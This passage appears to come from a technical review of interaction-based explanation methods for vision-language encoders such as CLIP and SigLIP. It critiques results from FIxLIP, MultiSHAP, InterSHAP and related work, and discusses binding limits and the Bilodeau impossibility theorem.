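| ViT-B/16 | SigLIP | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
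| ViT-B/16 | SigLIP-2 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ViT-L/16 | SigLIP | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| ViT-L/16 | SigLIP-2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The FIxLIP paper concludes that SigLIP-2 "can be more faithfully explained" with patch–word interactions than CLIP. PGR does not support this wording, because it does not compare the explanation with the encoder's scores. It also depends little on how well pairwise interactions can describe the encoder. With enough masks, each FIxLIP coefficient for a pair equals the pair's average second difference, even when interactions among larger groups of tokens cause a large error in the overall fit. An encoder could therefore have a perfect PGR even if pairwise interactions described its scores badly.

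SigLIP-2's higher PGR mainly reflects a difference between the encoders: averaged over the masks, its score rises for the right pairs and falls for the wrong ones more consistently than CLIP's does. The main exception is sampling error, which gives weak interactions random signs and pulls PGR towards 0.5. Comparing how much of the variance in masked scores the fit explains for each encoder would show which one is better described by pairwise interactions.

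Two other differences complicate the comparison. SigLIP's tokenizer splits "goldfish" and "ipod" into several pieces, so Baniecki and colleagues left out captions with these words for the SigLIP models. With four objects, this leaves only three of the ten combinations. The ViT-B/32 models also use different image sizes, so SigLIP-2 has an 8 × 8 grid, which divides evenly between the four pictures, unlike CLIP's 7 × 7 grid. The grid cannot fully explain SigLIP-2's lead, because it still leads CLIP by 0.05 to 0.07 with the ViT-B/16 models, which share a 14 × 14 grid.

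Baniecki and colleagues also write that smaller models are generally easier to explain than larger ones. PGR falls with size for SigLIP-2, from about 0.90 to about 0.84, but for the original SigLIP the large model scores as high as the base model or slightly higher. Larger models in the table tend to have more patches, which means more coefficients to estimate from the same number of scores. The decline for SigLIP-2 may therefore come partly from noisier estimates.

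### MultiSHAP's four patterns

Wang and Wang used MultiSHAP to examine whether positive interactions ("synergy") and negative ones ("suppression") help or harm a model. They describe four patterns and illustrate them with individual cases. The synergy ratio in the table is the share of the total absolute interaction that comes from positive interactions.

| Pattern | Case | Answer | Synergy ratio |
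|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful synergy | Diagnosing a rare syndrome from a face | Right | 0.54 |
| Harmful synergy | Naming the colour of a bottle top in a fridge | Wrong | 0.62 |
| Helpful suppression | Deciding whether two dogs are both white | Right | 0.41 |
| Harmful suppression | Diagnosing the same syndrome in another patient | Wrong | 0.46 |

In the first patient, the positive interactions lie on the eyes, the area between the eyebrows, and the groove above the lip, where doctors look for signs of Cornelia de Lange syndrome. In the fridge image, they lie on colourful objects lower down, and the model answers "orange" instead of "white". The white dog has negative interactions, which Wang and Wang interpret as the model filtering out misleading evidence. In the second patient, the eyes and mouth have negative interactions, and the model diagnoses a different syndrome.

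These four cases come from question-answering models that mix image and text inside one network, so they are not evidence about contrastive encoders. They are also hard to interpret because the paper first defines the explained score as the model's score for the answer it gave, then as its score for the correct answer. These scores differ when the model is wrong, and each of the two harmful patterns makes sense under a different definition. If the score is for the correct answer, "white", then positive interactions with the colourful objects supported that answer and cannot explain the error. If the score is for the wrong syndrome the model chose, then negative interactions around the eyes and mouth counted against the error.

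The dogs example is a problem under either definition, because the answer "no" was correct and a negative interaction lowers the score for "no". The interaction can have helped only if it lowered the score for "yes" even more, and an explanation of one answer's score cannot show that.

The published numbers contain errors too. The positive and negative parts should add up to the total interaction, but for the second patient they add up to 50.77, while the table lists 67.78. For a question about a piece of fruit, they add up to 53.08, while the table lists 67.65. A third row is off by 0.90. The two large discrepancies affect the only two examples of harmful suppression. The printed ratios are consistent with the parts, so the totals are probably wrong. If the totals and the negative parts were correct instead, both cases would count as synergy.

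CLIP appears in the four retrieval cases, which are easier to interpret. For a photograph of a baby with a banana, the correct caption had a synergy ratio of 0.57. A caption that named a watermelon and the wrong hand had a ratio of 0.47, with negative interactions between "watermelon" and the banana. For a photograph of onions, the correct caption had a ratio of 0.60 and a caption about watermelons had 0.50. These results agree with those of Moeller and colleagues on hard negative captions, though two photographs add little to their evidence. Averages over 500 examples per dataset lie between 0.52 and 0.56 for all the models, close to the 0.5 that noise alone would produce.

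### Gaze before the object's name

Psychologists have long known that people look at things they expect to hear mentioned next. In a 1999 experiment by Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide, participants saw a boy, a cake and several toys. When they heard "the boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake before it was named. When they heard "the boy will move", they did not favour the cake, because the boy could move any of the objects.

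In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) looked for the same pattern in CLIP. They used the original 18 images, each with a person, four objects and two sentences that differed only in the verb. For four CLIP models, they computed integrated Jacobians for each complete sentence and added up the interactions of the words up to each point in the sentence. They set negative values to zero and scaled the rest to sum to one. Their measure was the target object's share minus the average share of the other objects.

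The table shows how much the more specific verb ("eat") raised this measure compared with the general one ("move").

| Encoder | At the verb and the following "the" | At the object's name |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 0.262 | −0.007 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, DataComp | 0.227 | 0.055 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 0.263 | 0.115 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, DFN | 0.318 | −0.034 |

All four effects before the name are statistically significant, but none of the effects at the name are. Across the models, the advantage was 0.267 before the name and 0.033 at the name. This pattern resembles the one in humans, although none of the models learned to predict upcoming words.

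Shankar and colleagues compared the result with two baselines. A visual saliency model, which predicts what stands out in a picture, produces the same output for both verbs because it ignores the sentence. A text-only baseline, which used CLIP's text encoder to compare the sentence so far with the objects' names, showed a weak effect in the same direction (p = 0.081), so the association between "eat" and "cake" may already exist in the text encoder. The researchers acknowledge that CLIP may have learned this association from captions without predicting anything from the sentence as a whole, and they propose testing two edible objects, one strongly and one weakly associated with eating.

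The object's name may also influence the earlier results. CLIP's text encoder lets each word use only the words before it, so the hidden vector for "eat" contains nothing about "cake". But the explanation measures how that vector affects the embedding of the complete sentence, and that effect can depend on every word in the sentence. Running the models on "The boy will eat" alone would prevent this.

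The researchers also tested a fifth model but excluded it because the target had a negative attribution as soon as the verb appeared. They regard this as a fault of the model or the procedure. They may be right, but excluding the model because of a negative value removes a case that did not fit.

### What a negative interaction means

Two papers co-authored by Sebastian Padó use the same method but treat negative attributions differently. Shankar and colleagues write that these attributions arise from strong mismatches, but discard them because researchers generally consider them unreliable. Moeller and colleagues treat them as a sign that CLIP penalises mismatches.

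The object and caption experiments favour reading negative values as penalties for mismatches. Values were negative for 65.6% of wrong pairs and at most 2.9% of correct ones, whereas noise would make about half of the wrong pairs and many of the correct ones negative. Möller and colleagues likewise interpreted negative values in text-only encoders as a way for the model to balance matches against mismatches. But most of these values vanished when the researchers explained the output instead of a late hidden layer, so such a penalty cannot be a simple fact about how the model treats two words.

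The gaze study's comparison offers only weak support for discarding negative values. None of the four models showed a significant effect before the object's name when attributions were left unscaled, but all four did when negative values were set to zero. A third version kept the negative values and shifted all the scores so that the lowest became zero. Three of the four models still showed the effect, with smaller p-values than before. Shifting every object by the same amount cannot change the difference between the target and the others, so this version must also have rescaled the scores in some way to improve on the raw ones. The raw scores may therefore have shown no significant effect because their sizes varied too much between sentences.

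Discarding negative values can also make sense when comparing explanations with human gaze, even if those values are reliable. Viewing time cannot fall below zero, so people may look at an object with a strongly negative value just as little as at one with a value of zero.

A third possibility is that many negative values are real but are not responses to a particular mismatch. An unrelated patch can have a negative interaction with a word simply because it makes the image embedding longer, as in the earlier example with two patches at right angles. A cat or a patch of grass could lower the score for "dog" in this way. Redundancy, which Wang and Wang mention, is another possible cause.

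Two experiments would help decide between these readings. The first would hide the cat's region while "dog" is the only visible word, then subtract the change in score that hiding the region causes with an empty caption. The negative interaction is real if the score consistently rises after this correction, and unreliable if the change has no consistent sign. The second would repeat the measurement with background regions of the same size and with objects that the caption doesn't mention. If the model penalizes confusing cats with dogs, the cat's region should interact more negatively with "dog" than the grass does. If the effect comes from embedding length, it should depend on how much each region adds to the embedding, regardless of what the region shows.

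The answer also affects how to interpret the pointing game. If most negative values only reflect the embedding's length, an encoder can get a high PGR without having learned to tell the named objects apart.

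## Limits of pairwise explanations

Single-token scores don't show which word goes with which region. Similarly, pairwise scores don't show which three tokens matter together. Suppose a photograph shows a black dog and a white cat. The captions "black dog, white cat" and "white dog, black cat" contain the same four words, so an encoder can score the correct one higher only if it matches the combination of an adjective and its noun to a patch.

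### A patch, an adjective and a noun

Two hypothetical models each give the dog patch up to 1 point for the correct caption. The first, a feature matcher, checks the colour and the animal separately. The second, a binding model, attaches the colour to the animal and gives the point only for the complete phrase.

| Visible with the dog patch | Feature matcher | Binding model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0 | 0 |
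| "black" only | 1/2 | 0 |
| "dog" only | 1/2 | 0 |
| "black" and "dog" | 1 | 1 |

For both models, FIxLIP at $p = 0.5$ and the Shapley interaction index give an interaction of 1/2 between the patch and each of the words "black" and "dog". A table of patch–word interactions therefore cannot show whether the model treats "black dog" as a phrase.

FIxLIP's full explanation also includes pairs of words. The interaction between "black" and "dog" is 1/2 in the binding model and 0 in the feature matcher. This difference is a useful clue, but it does not show whether the phrase depends on the dog patch. A third model could have the same main effects and pairwise terms that FIxLIP fits to the binding model, but no three-way effect. Its pairwise explanation would be identical, even though the two words would still interact when the patch is hidden.

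The earlier count of undetermined quantities extends to this case. If a score consists only of effects that join one of $m$ patches, one of $a$ adjectives and one of $n$ nouns, each pairwise interaction is proportional to a sum over the missing third token. These sums leave

$$(m-1)(a-1)(n-1)$$

quantities undetermined. With two of each there is one, and with four of each there are 27 out of 64.

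Baniecki and colleagues found a possible three-way effect in CLIP ViT-B/16. One patch of a photograph contains the "T" and part of the "O" of a printed word. It interacts strongly with another patch of the same word and with the caption's word "town". They write that this may suggest a third-order interaction, but separate pairwise effects could produce the same picture. To tell them apart, one can calculate the interaction between the two patches with "town" visible and with it hidden:

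$$\Delta_{ijk}(S) = \Delta_{ij}(S\cup\{k\}) - \Delta_{ij}(S)$$

Testing for a three-way effect among three tokens takes eight scores for each set $S$ of other visible tokens, one for each combination of the three being shown or hidden. If the third-order difference of these scores were zero for every $S$, that would rule out a three-way effect. A nonzero difference would have to be compared with the difference for unrelated words, because dividing by the embedding's length also creates some three-way effects.

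### What the encoder itself cannot bind

If CLIP gives both captions about the black dog the same score, a more detailed explanation will not reveal any binding, because there is none to reveal. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, studies this failure through the binding margin, which is the score of the correct caption minus the score of the caption with the attributes exchanged:

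$$M = f(x)\cdot\big[g(t) - g(t')\big]$$

Here both encoders produce vectors of length 1, $t$ is the correct caption, and $t'$ is the exchanged one. If the text encoder ignores word order, $g(t)$ and $g(t')$ are equal and the margin is zero for every image. The simplified encoder from earlier ignores word order if each word's vector does not depend on its position or neighbours. A patch–word table describes that encoder perfectly, even though the encoder cannot bind.

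The dot product does not prevent binding, however, because the text encoder can combine "black" and "dog" before the model computes the dot product. Lo shows that, for a finite collection of scenes, embeddings exist that score the correct caption above every other caption. Embeddings can also rank every object in a scene above every absent object if the number of objects in the scene is at most half the number of embedding dimensions, or 256 objects for a 512-dimensional CLIP model.

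The embeddings of deployed models also allow a positive margin. Lo measured the distance between the text embeddings of exchanged captions in 18 models, using two objects and two colours. The distance averaged 0.24 for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 0.30 for the base-size SigLIP-2. The margin cannot exceed this distance, but a margin of 0.24 would be large, since the cosine for a literal picture is only about 0.30. The text encoders therefore distinguish the captions, although the image embedding may not reflect the difference.

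Requiring paraphrases to have similar embeddings does not explain the failure either. If the embeddings of both captions have a cosine similarity of at least $1-\delta$ with that of a neutral list of the same objects and colours, they can be at most $2\sqrt{2\delta}$ apart. In all 18 models, the actual distance was only about 25% to 35% of this limit. The distance still matters in practice. Across 14 models on SugarCrepe, a benchmark of subtly wrong captions, the average distance for each type of error correlated with accuracy at 0.99.

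Lo attributes much of the failure to training. In a simplified contrastive loss with one wrong caption per example, the benefit of binding is at most

$$(\pi + \pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2$$

plus a term that is tiny when other captions are easy to reject. Here $\pi$ is the share of examples whose wrong caption is a deliberate exchange, and $\pi_{\text{impl}}$ is the chance that a random caption happens to contain the same objects and attributes. Both are close to zero in web data, so a model can get nearly the lowest possible loss without binding. NegCLIP, whose training included exchanged captions, used the largest share of the available distance, at 35%. The comparison is not clean, because NegCLIP also differs from the other fine-tuned models in its training data and in how many of its parameters were retrained.

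The simplest way to distinguish a limit of the encoder from a limit of the explanation is to score both the correct caption and the one with swapped attributes. If the scores are equal, the encoder did not bind the attributes in this example. An encoder that only matches individual features would have the same patch–word table for both captions, and every entry would be accurate. It would still be wrong to infer from the link between "black" and the dog that the model had understood "black dog". If the correct caption scores higher, the explanation must account for the difference, and the patch–word table may not be enough.

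### Searching for larger groups

An input of 196 patches and 30 text tokens contains 1,898,400 groups of three. A regression with one coefficient per group would have nearly as many unknowns as the 2.1 million scores FIxLIP normally computes. Methods for groups larger than pairs therefore must assume that most groups do not matter.

*SPEX* (2025), a method for language models, makes this assumption and writes the game as

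$$v(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq N} F(T)\,(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$$

Each term corresponds to a set $T$ of tokens, and its sign depends on whether an even or odd number of those tokens are visible. SPEX searches for the few sets with large coefficients, using a decoding technique from communications engineering. For $s$ such sets with at most $d$ tokens each, the computation grows roughly as $s \times d \times n$, where $n$ is the total number of tokens, while listing every set of $d$ tokens would grow as $n^d$. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, the sets SPEX found agreed with human annotations.

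Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), needs about a tenth as many model calls. It assumes that important groups usually have important subgroups, and works less well when they do not. The binding model fits this assumption because, when it is written in the form above, all eight coefficients for the patch and the two words have the same size, 1/8. The requirement that few groups matter is more doubtful for images than for text. A dog may cover ten patches, each with its own weak link to the phrase "black dog", whereas a sentence may depend on a few decisive words.

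*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) extends integrated gradients to larger groups of features. Applying this method to an image patch and two words in a dual encoder would require second derivatives of the text encoder, whereas integrated Jacobians need only first derivatives.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, 2026) studies the search for a minimal set of input features that is provably enough to fix a prediction. This search takes exponential time in the worst case, even if features interact only in groups of a fixed maximum size. It becomes tractable when the interactions are sparse.

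### Phrases instead of word pieces

The order of an interaction depends on the choice of units. If "black dog" is a single unit, its interaction with the dog patch is pairwise. ParseFIxLIP, Rymarski and colleagues' extension of FIxLIP for BiomedCLIP, groups text tokens this way. It hides all the tokens in a group together, so "saddle embolus" never appears as "sad" without "dle".

One comparison covered four kinds of text unit: the original word pieces, whole words, noun phrases, and groups that join a word to its grammatical modifiers. The parser spaCy identified the phrases and modifiers. For 128 captions of fewer than ten words, noun phrases and modifier groups gave the best fit. Their median rank correlation with the model's scores was close to 0.9, and their median adjusted $R^2$, the share of variance explained, penalized for the number of coefficients, was above 0.7. In the insertion/deletion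 test, the modifier groups averaged 0.79 and the word pieces 0.73, although the standard deviations were 0.41 and 0.34.

For captions of more than 30 words, grouping greatly improved the adjusted $R^2$, but the word pieces scored slightly higher on insertion/deletion. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that the word pieces tracked the model's attention to adverbs and background noise, and describe the word pieces' score as slightly inflated. But if BiomedCLIP responds to those words, a faithful explanation should include them. Grouping makes an explanation easier to read, but sometimes hides irrelevant words that influence the model.

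According to the paper's introduction, standard methods give negative adjusted $R^2$ values on long captions, but this happened for only two samples. With 70 units, a pairwise explanation has 2,485 coefficients besides the constant. If the adjustment counts all 50,000 sampled masks, adjusted $R^2$ is negative only if the ordinary $R^2$ is below about 5%. The fit on these two samples was therefore very poor even before the penalty for the number of coefficients, unless the adjustment used far fewer masks.

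The fits also describe different games, because grouping units rules out masks that split a phrase. The model's scores on the remaining masks may simply be easier to predict. Testing every explanation on the same masks, including some that split phrases, would show how much of the improvement remains.

Grouping words into phrases can capture meaning that the separate words miss. For a caption containing "the right kidney", the separate words did not distinguish the two kidneys, but the noun phrase was linked to the correct one. The result depends on the parser, however, which separated "breast" from "nodule" in another caption.

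Treating a phrase as one unit also hides how its words work together. If "black dog" is one unit, the feature matcher and the binding model both add 1 point when the phrase and the patch are visible. The explanation correctly links the phrase to the dog, but it cannot show whether the model bound the colour to the animal without results for the separate words as well.

### Masked inputs and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

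An interaction measured by masking can come partly from the model's reaction to an unnatural input. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly showed this in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) with models that predict the survival of brain tumour patients from tissue images and gene activity. In one model, interaction between the two inputs made up 3.0% of the output when the masked input was replaced with the average of all patients, 3.5% when it was replaced with another patient's data, and 12.1% when it was replaced with zeros.

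FIxLIP's neutral patches are less extreme, but large flat squares are still unusual in photographs, and a higher $p$ only reduces their number. Repeating an explanation with blurred patches, or with patches from other photographs, would show which interactions depend on the choice of replacement patch.

A more general objection applies even when the baseline is reasonable. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether an attribution can show how a model responds to changes in a feature near its current value. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness, also called efficiency, means that the attributions add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.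 Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy both.

A feature's attribution does not show which way the output will move if the feature increases slightly. Suppose a model has one feature, and its output is 0 when the feature is at its baseline of 0 and 1 when the feature is at its current value of 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 in every such model, but a small increase from the current value might raise the output in one and lower it in another.

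The theorem extends this to many features. It assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with suitable piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which moderately large neural networks can do. It also assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood in question. A user who tries to distinguish two possible local behaviours from the attribution alone then faces the limit

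$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the guaranteed rate of correct answers for models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the corresponding rate for models with the second. Random guessing achieves the same trade-off. This is a worst-case result over all models in the class, so it does not prove that Shapley values are uninformative for a particular trained CLIP model. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments.

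The theorem concerns features that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof also works for discrete features with more than a few values. It does not directly cover the games in the masking sections, where a token has only two states, visible and hidden. Predicting the effect of turning a patch grey is therefore a different problem from predicting the effect of making it slightly brighter. GAME, Grad-ECLIP and the Banzhaf methods also fall outside the theorem because they are not complete, though this does not make them reliable for such predictions.

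The theorem, as stated, does not cover pairwise scores, because it defines an attribution as one value per feature for each output. But pairwise scores have the same difficulty. Any masking method, whether it scores single tokens, pairs or triples, uses only the model's outputs on masked versions of the input. Two models can produce the same outputs on all of these versions and still respond in opposite ways when the patch becomes slightly brighter. The method will give both models the same explanation.

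*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that common explanations are uninformative without strong assumptions about the model, but can be informative for simple models, as SHAP is for shallow decision trees. For a pairwise explanation of CLIP, the corresponding assumption is that pairs describe the scores well. A user can test this on new masks, but a good fit there doesn't show that the explanation holds for changes other than masking.

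Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect whether a small change to a ten-pixel watermark affects a sufficiently smooth model, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. Many questions about CLIP can be answered with far fewer evaluations, such as whether replacing "dog" with "wolf" lowers the score for a photograph, which only requires scoring both captions.

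### Reading thousands of interactions

The 226 tokens mentioned above form more than 25,000 pairs, too many to read when each is drawn as a line. FIxLIP's visualisations therefore let the user choose one token and see only its interactions, which Baniecki and colleagues call conditioning. Choosing a word produces a heatmap over the 196 patches. In the picture of an elephant and a white bird, choosing "elephant" mainly highlights the elephant's body and the word "small" in the caption.

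Conditioning makes each view readable but still leaves 226 possible views, so it suits a specific question, such as what the model matched with "bird", better than an open search for anything unusual. Conditioning also cannot distinguish a three-way effect from several pairwise ones, as the example of the word "town" shows.

Even a simple heatmap depends on its colour scale. When Baniecki and colleagues converted the elephant explanation to single-token scores and coloured the image and the caption on separate scales, the patch with the bird and the word "elephant" both appeared at full strength. A shared scale showed that the word had the higher score.

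*MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people understand a model better when they see interactions. Participants predicted the outputs of three models that combine several types of input. Some saw only the importance of single features, while others also saw interactions between the inputs. Each setting had three participants and 20 examples.

| Task | Single features: correct predictions | With interactions: correct predictions |
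|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about images | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| Classifying films by genre | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Recognising sentiment in videos | 71.7% | 76.7% |

The improvements amount to about two, one and one more correct answers out of 20. In two of the three tasks, they are smaller than the standard deviation between participants in either setting. Baniecki and colleagues cite this work as showing that visualising interactions is necessary for understanding complex models. The results support only the weaker conclusion that it may help, and three people per setting are too few to estimate how much. The experiment also did not include CLIP.

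Other information sometimes helped more. Accuracy on the image questions rose from 65.0% to 81.7% when participants also saw what the model's internal features responded to, similar examples from the dataset, and how the features contributed to the answer. But it fell to 61.7% when the only addition was what the features responded to. Liang and colleagues warn that too much information may overwhelm users.

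Their study also includes an error that correct interactions could not explain. LXMERT, the question-answering model, was right on only 5.5% of examples in which blue was the correct or predicted answer. The model often linked the words to the right part of the image but named the wrong colour. Participants found internal features that responded to colour questions, which led the researchers to a preprocessing bug that had swapped the red and blue channels of the images. A patch–word table shows which parts of the image the model linked to which words, but the error may lie in how the model represented the contents of those parts.

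### When a pairwise explanation is unnecessary

Some models combine image and text by adding the evidence from each. Separate maps for the two inputs are then enough, because no patch changes the effect of any word. An early test for this was EMAP, which Jack Hessel and Lillian Lee introduced in 2020. For a score $s(x,t)$, it calculates the part that no sum of an image effect and a text effect can reproduce:

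$$s_{\text{int}}(x,t) = s(x,t) - \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,s(x',t) - \mathbb{E}_{t'}\,s(x,t') + \mathbb{E}_{x',t'}\,s(x',t')$$

The averages are over the images and texts in a dataset. Removing the interaction part and measuring how much accuracy drops shows whether the model needs interaction for its task. As Liang and colleagues note, Hessel and Lee found that models can do well on some image–text tasks without interaction.

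InterSHAP, from 2025, measures instead how much of the output comes from interaction, whether or not that interaction makes the answer more accurate. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, treat each whole input as one player. For one image and one caption, with main effects $m_I$ and $m_T$ and interaction $D$, the share is

$$\frac{|D|}{|D| + |m_I| + |m_T|}$$

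If the numbers in the first invented example describe a whole image and a whole caption, the share is 6/9, or 67%. For a dataset, InterSHAP averages each effect over the examples before taking absolute values.

A high InterSHAP share shows that a model's output depends on combinations of inputs, but those combinations may not be useful. Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on artificial data. The share was 0% for a function that needed only one input and 99.7% for one that needed both. It was 57.8% for a neural network trained on random data, even though the data contained nothing useful to learn. EMAP found almost no interactions in that network because removing them barely changed its accuracy.

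Swift and colleagues used InterSHAP to test a common belief that models predict cancer survival better when they learn interactions between tissue images and gene activity. They trained four types of model on data from 575 patients with glioma, a kind of brain tumour. Interaction made up 3.0% to 4.8% of the models' output. The least accurate model had the highest share, and a model that explicitly multiplied features of the two inputs had only 3.7%.

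The formulas printed in this study count only half of $D$ as interaction and add the other half to the contributions of the two inputs, so a small interaction would appear about half as large as under the original definition. However, these formulas would give an interaction share of only about 33% for purely interactive artificial data, whereas Swift and colleagues report 99.7%, so their software probably used the original definition. Even if it used the printed formulas, doubling the reported interaction shares would leave them below 10%, and the conclusion that these models are nearly additive would stand.

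A model that predicts survival from a tissue image and a gene profile can add the evidence from each, but CLIP has to judge whether an image and a caption match, which neither can show alone. If CLIP's score were the sum of an image effect and a caption effect, the same caption would score highest for every image. In a training batch of $N$ pairs, the average loss for choosing the right caption would then be at least $\log N$, the same as for random guessing. For CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs, that is about 10.4. A CLIP model that matches images to captions better than chance must therefore use interaction between the two.

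CLIP encodes images and text separately but multiplies the encoders' outputs, so it is not additive. The glioma models also received summaries from separately trained encoders, and Swift and colleagues acknowledge that these may have removed interactions that joint training would preserve. Training can also change the amount of interaction. In *MSCR*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for predicting better than an average of single-input predictions, which raised the InterSHAP share.

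For one image and caption, four scores are enough to calculate $D$ and the two main effects. If $D$ is small, separate maps may well be enough. Even when $D$ is large, if the caption names only one thing, a single-token map usually shows where that thing is.

A large $D$ does not show which words go with which regions. The matched, swapped and undiscriminating cat–dog games all have an InterSHAP share of 100%. $D$ can also be small because strong interactions cancel, as in the game where correct pairs score 1 and wrong pairs score −1.
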